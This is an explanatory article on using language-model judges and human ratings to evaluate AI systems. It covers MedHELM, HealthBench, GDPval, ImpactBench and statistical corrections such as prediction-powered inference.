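Designers can also adapt a task to what LLM judges do well. Burkert and colleagues considered these judges unreliable in languages with little training data, so in M-GATE the model translates its translation back into English, and the judges only compare that English text with the original. The judges agreed with the linguists about as well for rare languages as for common ones. But the judges never see the translation itself, so a bad translation can score well if the model undoes its own mistakes when translating back.

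### Can a judge be better than its raters?

If raters miss errors, a good judge should sometimes disagree with them. Agreement with people can't show whether it disagrees for the right reasons.

A language model judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other because it is more accurate than they are. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time about whether an answer contains an error, the judge is right 95% of the time, and all their mistakes are independent. Two raters then agree on 68% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while the judge agrees with a rater on 77% (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2).

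But a much worse judge, one that is right only 80% of the time, can reach the same 77% if it and the rater are both wrong on 8.5% of the answers instead of the 4% expected by chance. This could easily happen if a confident tone misleads them both. A researcher who sees only the 77% can't tell which of the two judges produced it.

Crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues often missed factual errors in assertive answers. A language model judge that caught these errors would look worse when tested against the workers' ratings, because it would disagree with them. Adding more raters would not help where most raters make the same mistakes.

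Researchers can show that a language model judges better than human raters if they know the right verdict from another source. They can plant errors in the answers, as Wu and Aji did, or use mathematics problems with known solutions. This works for facts but not for questions of taste, where people's opinions are the only standard.

He and colleagues recommend claiming that a judge can replace raters only for tasks and criteria on which it has proved reliable, and keeping people for the disputed items. That could still leave people with a lot of work, since half of the commit messages were disputed on how well they explained a change. The recommendation is also hard to apply to new answers, because researchers learn which ones are disputed only after several people have rated them.

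## Experts who write the criteria and check the judge

Since 2025, several benchmarks have had experts specify what a good answer must contain instead of grading every open-ended answer. A language model judge then applies these criteria to all the outputs, and experts grade a sample to check its verdicts. Each criterion, like a stored reference, can be reused without taking more of an expert's time. The scores depend on the quality of the criteria and on how well the judge interprets them.

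### Clinicians who define the tasks

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adapted HELM to medicine. The team started with tasks from a published review of language models in health care. One clinician helped them arrange these into 98 tasks, 21 subcategories and five categories, ranging from diagnostic support to hospital administration. Twenty-nine clinicians from 14 specialties reviewed the list. They put 96.7% of the subcategories in the intended category and rated the list's coverage of routine medical work 4.21 out of 5. After reading their 107 comments, the team expanded the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

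The 96.7% mainly shows the categories are easy to tell apart. Someone with little medical knowledge could see that "documenting patient visits" belongs under "clinical note generation". The coverage rating and the comments are better evidence that the list is complete, but 26 of the 29 clinicians worked at Stanford. Clinicians in a rural practice or another country's health system might have named other tasks.

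The clinicians also did not decide how much each task should count. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark. Each of the 35 benchmarks has equal weight in a model's overall result, so clinical decision support, with ten benchmarks, counts twice as much as administration, with five.

### How closely MedHELM's jury matches clinicians

Thirteen of the benchmarks require free-text answers. Three of the nine models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, also act as the jury, and each scores these answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. An answer's score is the average of the nine ratings, so good writing can make up for errors. If every judge gives a clinical note 1 for accuracy and 5 for the other two criteria, the note averages 3.67, although it could be dangerous to use.

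To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 outputs on the same three criteria, with at least two clinicians per output. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the clinicians' average ratings and each of three automatic scores, along with the average correlation between pairs of clinicians. BERTScore uses a language model to estimate how similar an output is in meaning to its reference. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

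| Outputs | Jury | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.47 (0.10–0.69) | 0.36 (0–0.63) | 0.44 (0.05–0.67) | 0.43 (0.30–0.59) |
| 31 clinical notes | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 25 answers to patients | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The sample is too small to support Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the jury is a valid substitute for clinicians. The jury's lead over BERTScore is much smaller than the width of the intervals, and on clinical notes even ROUGE-L came closer to the clinicians than the jury did. Nobody compared the jury with clinicians on the other 11 open-ended benchmarks.

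A value of 0.47 is not high. On a scale by Koo and Li, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses, anything below 0.5 is poor. Cicchetti's more lenient scale, which *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning* applies to ratings of bone surgery, calls 0.40 to 0.59 fair. MedHELM's figure is also for the average of two sets of ratings, which is more reliable than either set alone. The equivalent figure for the agreement between one set and the other is lower:

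0.47 / (2 − 0.47) = 0.31

As with M-GATE, the comparison also favors the jury, because the jury was compared with the average of at least two clinicians, while each clinician was compared with a single colleague. If pairs of clinicians reach an agreement of 0.43, one clinician compared with the average of two others should reach about 0.50. The jury's 0.47 is therefore not evidence that it agrees with clinicians better than they agree with each other.

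Bedi and colleagues also put each rater's scores on a common scale before comparing them, so the correlation can't show whether the jury's scores are generally too high. A hospital needs to know this to judge whether the best model's notes are good enough to use.

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the journal version, covers 37 benchmarks and adds a test of other juries. Seven combinations of three judges agreed on the best and worst models in 12 of 13 datasets. The choice of judges therefore made little difference, but the juries could still share faults. The paper also reports that the jury's scores were much better than the automatic metrics in only about a third of cases, and much worse in more than a quarter.

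Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrower. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a jury of ten language models decided only whether a clinical summary contained a given fact. Its verdicts matched the majority of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. *RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates health assistants, replaced broad judgments with a tree of yes-or-no criteria, and the intraclass correlation with a panel of six experts rose from 0.29 to 0.88. These studies used different tasks from MedHELM's, but they suggest that much of the disagreement comes from using a single score to rate something as broad as completeness.

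### A rubric for each conversation

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses such narrow questions on a large scale. The tested model writes the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote a rubric for every conversation. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and the grader marks it as met or not.

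Suppose a user writes that their chest has felt tight for an hour and asks which antacid to take. A made-up rubric and the verdicts on one reply might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | +10 | yes |
| Explains that a heart attack can feel like indigestion | +6 | yes |
| Mentions breathlessness or pain spreading to the arm | +4 | no |
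| Recommends trying an antacid first | −8 | yes |

The reply earns 16 points and loses 8. Dividing the total of 8 by the 20 points available gives a score of 0.40.

Suppose the reply also recommends a dangerous dose of a blood thinner. No criterion mentions blood thinners, so the score is still 0.40, although a physician who read the whole reply would probably fail it. Sound advice that the rubric's author had not thought of would also add nothing to the score. The author could add a general criterion, such as "contains no false medical claims", but the grader would then need medical knowledge to apply it.

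Physicians anticipate many faults in their rubrics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear with search results. About 30% of the 41,180 criteria described content to avoid. The median answer had 12 criteria, which is detailed for one reply but can't cover every mistake.

The points are also a matter of judgment. If the penalty for the antacid advice were 16 points instead of 8, the example reply would score zero. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because its physicians set such weights without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. It proposes generating criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. Readers could then trace each criterion to a source, but guidelines don't cover everything a patient might ask.

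Rubrics can reward long answers too, because a reply that mentions more things usually meets more criteria. Bedi and colleagues complain that HealthBench favors exhaustive, risk-averse replies, which may not suit a doctor who wants a quick answer. A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, and *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the benchmark's score as adjusted for length.

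### Checking HealthBench's grader

HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, considers each criterion separately. To check it, physicians gave 60,896 grades to 29,511 replies, about two per reply, using 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 against these grades, and 0.707 in its own repeat of the test on 3,000 items.

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". It prevents a grader from scoring well by always giving the more common verdict. If 80% of the criteria are met and a grader marks every one "met", its F1 is 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

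The repeat test shows that the result is stable, but to decide whether 0.71 is good enough, we also need to know how well physicians agree with each other, which can depend on the model they grade. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar benchmark in Chinese, separate groups of 90 and 45 physicians each made the same set of 82,500 decisions. Macro-F1 between them fell below 0.6 in about 6% of cases for the three models on which they agreed best, and in about 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. One overall figure for a grader can therefore hide how uncertain the human verdicts are for some models.

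The check of GPT-4.1 also leaves out most of the criteria that physicians wrote. In the study of AI Overviews, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation, but the physicians' grades cover only the shared criteria. GPT-4.1 may be better at checking for a particular symptom than at applying a general standard, but it's impossible to tell from these grades.

Even a specific criterion leaves some decisions to the grader. The judge's prompt in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) includes a rule that an answer needn't contain every example listed after "such as" in a criterion. Without the rule, a strict judge could fail an answer that the criterion's author would have accepted.

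### Professionals who compare whole pieces of work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has experts judge the work as a whole, so they can penalize faults that no one foresaw. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. A task might require a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides, and the average task takes a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. They could reject a piece of work for any reason and had to explain their choice.

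The explanations show what a rubric would have needed to include. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not fully follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the human expert's.

Testing one model this way takes about 2,000 hours of professional work. Each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model at more than an hour each. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and other models had recognizable styles.

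OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. The researchers recorded each verdict as 1 if the model's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's was better. They defined agreement as:

agreement = 1 − |difference between the two verdicts|

If one rater calls a tie and the other a win, that counts as half an agreement. On average, two experts agreed 71% of the time by this measure, and the grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. Two raters who each chose the three verdicts at random and equally often would agree 56% of the time. The experts exceed that baseline by 15 points and the grader by 10, so the grader achieves only about two thirds of the experts' agreement beyond chance. The exact share depends on how common ties are.

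The grader agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because it is biased toward its own company's output. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those requiring internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues offer it as a cheaper option but still recommend comparisons by human experts.

A comparison does not record how bad the losing work is. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they called about 29% bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that could have done serious harm. In another 23%, they disagreed with the original verdict and preferred GPT-5's work. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the human's. For risky work, also asking how severe the faults are would be worth the extra time.

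### More than 800 criteria and a small panel

ImpactBench, released in 2026 by the MIT Media Lab and other institutions, uses expert judgment much more sparingly. It tests whether models support or harm their users, such as by helping students think for themselves or by encouraging emotional dependence. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, draws 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Each metric describes one behavior and classifies it as good or bad, so the judge only has to decide whether the behavior occurred.

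Language models do most of the remaining work. They draft the metrics, which researchers then review, and write six scenarios per metric, three for teenagers and three for adults. Another model plays the user and puts pressure on the tested model over several exchanges. Testing ten models on all six scenarios for each of the 809 metrics produces 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desired behavior in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behavior in 53.1%.

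In MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, the project's own experts reviewed scenarios covering 10.5% of the suite and considered 75.9% of them good tests of their metrics. They agreed with the judge's verdict in 80.5% of assessments and disagreed in 6.9%. An external panel then gave 297 ratings on 18 metrics. The panel's majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667.

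The panel covered only about 2% of the metrics, and the announcement doesn't explain how the team chose them. Choosing them at random would have made them a fair sample of the suite. The announcement doesn't give the number of cases either, but the 83.3% match rate matches 15 out of 18, which would mean one case per metric. If so, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 59% to 96%.

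The majority verdict also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures their agreement with each other, ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 depending on the metric. A judge that agrees with a narrow majority gets as much credit as one that agrees with a unanimous panel. The experts came from psychology, communication and the study of how people use AI, but the metrics also cover medicine, law and personal finance.

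ImpactBench could miss unforeseen faults despite its hundreds of metrics, because it scores each conversation on only one of them. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in a conversation designed to test privacy, the advice doesn't affect the score. The transcripts are public, so experts could read some without a list of criteria and note anything harmful, which would be a cheap way to find new metrics.

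The behaviors are also only indirect evidence of how a model affects users. The MIT team acknowledges that a model can pass a test of whether it supports people's independence without making anyone more independent. Clinicians and teachers can judge which behaviors are likely to help users, but confirming that those behaviors help requires studying the users themselves.

### Choosing what to check

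Choosing a judge only by its overall agreement with experts can lead to the wrong choice, even when the expert check is large. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open-weight models with clinical experts on German hospital texts. One task was to find harmful errors in letters to patients. A version of Qwen3 with detailed rules in its prompt found 90% of them, more than any other judge, but had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts, at 0.52. A reasoning version of the same model raised fewer false alarms but found only 62% of the errors.

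Choosing a judge by overall agreement would have ruled out the one that caught the most errors. For patient safety, a false alarm that a clinician can dismiss is usually better than a missed error, so the experts should check how many real errors each judge misses. For ranking models, they should check whether the judge picks the same winners as they do. In a comparison of discharge summaries, replacing the experts with a language model changed 41.7% of the winners. These results come from German texts and models that hospitals can run themselves, so stronger commercial models might do better.

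## Correcting many automatic scores with a few human ones

When people rate a sample of outputs to check a judge, their ratings can also correct the judge's scores. If the judge passes too many answers in the sample, it probably passes too many of the rest, and researchers can subtract the excess.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general version of this correction in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It applies whenever researchers have many machine-learning predictions and a few trusted measurements to check them against. In a benchmark, the predictions are the judge's scores and the measurements are human ratings.

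### How the correction works

The estimate of a model's average score has two parts:

estimate = judge's mean on all outputs + mean of (human score − judge's score) on the outputs that have both

Suppose an automatic judge marks 10,000 answers from one model as pass or fail, and passes 80% of them. People rate a random 200 of these answers and pass 74%, while the judge passes 81% of the same 200. The judge is 7 points too lenient on the sample, so the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 0.80 + (0.74 − 0.81) = 0.73.

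The human ratings alone would have given 0.74, which is nearly the same. The correction mainly adds precision. The judge passed slightly more answers in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample contains slightly more good answers than the full set, and the estimate allows for this. Its standard error is:

standard error = √(variance of (human − judge) / n + variance of judge's scores / N)

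Here n is 200 and N is 10,000. The formula treats the two sets as separate, which makes little difference at these sizes. If the judge and the raters differ on 15% of the answers, the variance of their difference is 0.15 − 0.07² = 0.145, and the standard error is 0.027. The standard error for the human ratings alone is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200) = 0.031. Reaching 0.027 without the judge would take about 60 more human ratings.

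The gain is much larger if the judge and the raters differ on only 5% of the answers. The judge can then be at most 5 points too lenient, so the second column uses an assumed gap of 3 points.

| | Differ on 15% | Differ on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean on 10,000 answers | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Judge's mean on the 200 rated answers | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Human mean on the 200 rated answers | 0.74 | 0.74 |
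| Corrected estimate | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Standard error | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| Human ratings needed for the same precision without a judge | about 260 | about 730 |

Running the judge on more answers hardly reduces the standard error. With a million answers instead of 10,000, it would still round to 0.027 in the first column, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human ratings.

A poor judge can even make the estimate worse. In the first example, the correction would be less precise than the human ratings alone if the judge and the raters differed on more than about 19% of the answers. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight w:

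estimate = human mean on the sample + w × (judge's mean on all outputs − judge's mean on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human ratings. The software sets the weight to minimize the variance. In the first example this weight is about 0.64, and the estimate from 200 ratings is then as precise as one from about 300 human ratings alone, compared with 260 for the original method.

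### Gains on real comparisons

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, tested the weighted version on 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena that compared 20 language models. They hid most of the votes, had GPT-4o-mini judge all the comparisons, and checked how well they could recover the models' Bradley-Terry strengths. Adding the judge's verdicts improved the estimates as much as collecting 20% to 25% more votes would have. With other judges, the gain was between 20% and 35%.

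Boyeau and colleagues found gains of about 50% when they evaluated image classifiers and models that predict the effects of mutations in a protein. On the protein task, the weighted method did better than the trusted measurements alone, while the unweighted method did worse.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the correction to search results, where people rate individual documents but the benchmark scores each query. HELM's search scenarios have the same structure.

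### Why the savings are limited

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge's value depends on the correlation r between its scores and the human ones. Even with unlimited judged outputs, a judge can multiply the value of each human rating by at most:

1 / (1 − r²)

They then proved that r² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half of the time but no more often than the model's answers. The factor is then at most two, so the correction saves at most half of the human ratings. The proof assumes that scores are pass-or-fail, that the rated outputs are a random sample, and that the method's estimates are right on average.

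This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 correctly. In the best case, the judge fails all ten wrong answers and also ten right ones. Half of the answers it fails are then right, and the factor is 1.8. If the judge instead passes five wrong answers and fails five right ones, the factor is about 1.25. A judge that passes everything is also right 90% of the time, but it provides no information, so the factor is 1.

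Agreement is 90% in all three cases, so a high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge will save many human ratings. It also does not guarantee that the judge's uncorrected scores will rank models correctly. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU in place of the correct ones, the order of HELM's top ten models changed considerably, although 79% of Llama's answers were right.

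They also calculated the best possible factor for real judges. On MMLU, it stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it approached two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the factor, but it still stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

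These models are old, but the limit is mathematical and applies to any judge that meets the conditions. A judge can exceed the limit if checking an answer is easier than producing one, for example because the judge sees a reference solution. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor rises to four. In the example with 5% disagreement, the gain could exceed two because the judge is right on 95% of the answers and the model on about 73%.

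Adding more judges is unlikely to help much if they make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models decide how pairs of sentences relate logically, a task on which people often disagree. They compared the spread of the models' answers with that of many people's. On three datasets, the 32 judges came about as close to the human spread as two to four randomly chosen people would. Li, Yu and Li estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would do hardly any better.

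### Scores with error bars

Evaluations that use a judge typically report its pass rate without a confidence interval, according to Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They propose an older correction, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it fails:

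estimate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example above, the judge passes 140 of the 148 answers that people passed and fails 30 of the 52 that people failed. Its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity 0.58, so the estimate is 0.72. The standard error is about 0.045, which is larger than the 0.031 from the human ratings alone.

This method still works if good answers are more common in the rated sample than in the full set, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference would give a biased estimate in that case.

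Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none was accurate enough for this correction to beat human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval. In another test on Arena data, they used a tenth of the votes to correct the judge's estimates of six models' win rates. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar strength. A ranking without intervals would not have shown that uncertainty.

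### Whether a correction carries over to new models

A benchmark would need the fewest human ratings if people rated only one model's outputs and the resulting correction worked for all later models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this on MMLU-Pro, where the true scores can be computed from the stored answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the difference estimated with each of two judges.

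| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| *PPI++* with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its confidence intervals excluded any lead for Gemma 3. Both judges were much worse at recognizing Gemma 3's wrong answers than Qwen's. For Gemma 3, Mistral Large's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09, where a sum of 1 would mean that its verdicts were unrelated to whether the answers were right. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by this sum minus 1, so small mismatches become large errors. Separate corrections got the direction right but overstated the lead.

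Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model and treating a large difference between models as a warning against a shared correction. But a shared correction can be wrong even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the judges seemed about equally accurate on both models, whose true scores were 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 6 to 9 points.

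Collecting new human ratings for every model is safer. At HELM's price of 35 cents per rating, 200 ratings would cost $70 per model and scenario, or $2,100 for 30 models on one scenario. That is less than the HELM team spent on rating summaries. However, if each model has a standard error of 0.027 and the errors are independent, two models would have to be about 7.5 points apart for the difference to be significant.

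### Choosing which outputs people rate

Researchers can get more from the same number of ratings by sending people the outputs on which the judge is most likely to be wrong. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that each output's chance of going to a rater should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. For pass-or-fail scores, the expected squared error is the expected rate of disagreement between judge and rater. Outputs above a certain level of uncertainty should always go to a person.

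Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 5% of 7,500 easy answers and 45% of 2,500 hard ones, or 15% overall. Each hard answer should then be three times as likely to be selected as each easy one, because √(0.45 / 0.05) = 3. With 200 ratings, people would rate about 100 answers from each group, compared with about 150 easy and 50 hard ones in a simple random sample.

The hard answers are now overrepresented, so the calculation has to weight each rated answer by the inverse of its chance of selection. Each easy answer stands for 75 answers and each hard one for 25. This keeps the estimate right on average, and in this example it reduces the variance by about a quarter. The gain disappears if the judge is equally unreliable everywhere, and it shrinks if researchers can't predict where the judge will fail. At the start, they have few ratings to learn this from.

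The same theory shows what share of outputs people should rate when both kinds of rating cost money and outputs are plentiful. If the judge costs a hundredth as much as a person, people should rate about 19% of the outputs when disagreement is 15%, as in the first example, and about 6% when it is 5%. Having people rate only 2%, as in the example, makes sense only if the judge is almost free or the budget for human ratings is fixed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses a similar two-stage design to plan how many ratings a study needs to detect a given difference, and it assigns more human ratings to the kinds of evaluation where the judge predicts people poorly.

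Other methods choose outputs to compare models rather than to estimate their average scores. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) prefer test items on which automatic scores vary or the models' outputs differ. In machine translation and summarization, they got the same result with only about 70% of the test data as with all of it. Without reweighting, though, scores on items chosen this way could exaggerate the differences between models.

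### When the assumptions fail

The basic method assumes that the rated outputs are a random sample of all outputs, or that researchers know each output's chance of selection and weight it accordingly. Suppose the judge in the last example is 2 points too lenient on easy answers and 22 points too lenient on hard ones, which averages to 7 points because three-quarters of the answers are easy. If researchers rate 100 answers of each kind but don't weight the ratings, they will subtract 12 points instead of 7 and get an estimate of 0.68 instead of 0.73. Collecting more ratings in the same way will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

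*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the guarantee also requires predictions that don't come from the data under analysis, so the judge must be independent of the rated sample. If a team rewrites the judge's prompt until it matches the 200 human ratings, the judge will look more accurate on those answers than it is on the rest, and the correction will be too small. The team needs one set of ratings for improving the prompt and another for the correction.

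Finally, the method treats human ratings as correct. If raters wrongly pass 4% of answers because they miss confidently stated errors, the corrected score will be about 4 points too high, however good the judge is. Random mistakes that cancel out on average do less harm, but they lower the correlation between the human ratings and the judge's scores, so the method saves fewer human ratings.

One remedy is to use expert ratings as the standard and treat crowd workers' ratings as the cheap but imperfect ones, since the formulas work for any pair of raters. When people disagree because their values differ, a single average may be the wrong target. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) estimates a separate average for each demographic group and collects more human ratings from the groups whose views the language model predicts worst.

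### Little sign of use in large benchmarks

Large holistic benchmarks don't seem to have adopted the correction. HELM Safety and HELM Capabilities use their judges' average scores uncorrected, and the teams behind MedHELM, M-GATE and ImpactBench used their human ratings only to check the judges. More generally, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluations either accept a judge's verdicts as true or adjust them with rules of thumb.

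Existing samples of human ratings can't always be reused for a correction. The 0.21-point gap between M-GATE's jury and its linguists comes from a sample that wasn't random, so adding that gap to every model's score could introduce a new error. MedHELM's 56 rated outputs are far too few to correct the scores of nine models on 13 open-ended benchmarks.

Percy Liang, the first author of the HELM paper, had already proposed an essentially equivalent method with Arun Chaganty and Stephen Mussman in 2018, as Dorner and colleagues point out. It made human ratings only about 10% more efficient, because the automatic metrics of the time predicted human judgments poorly.
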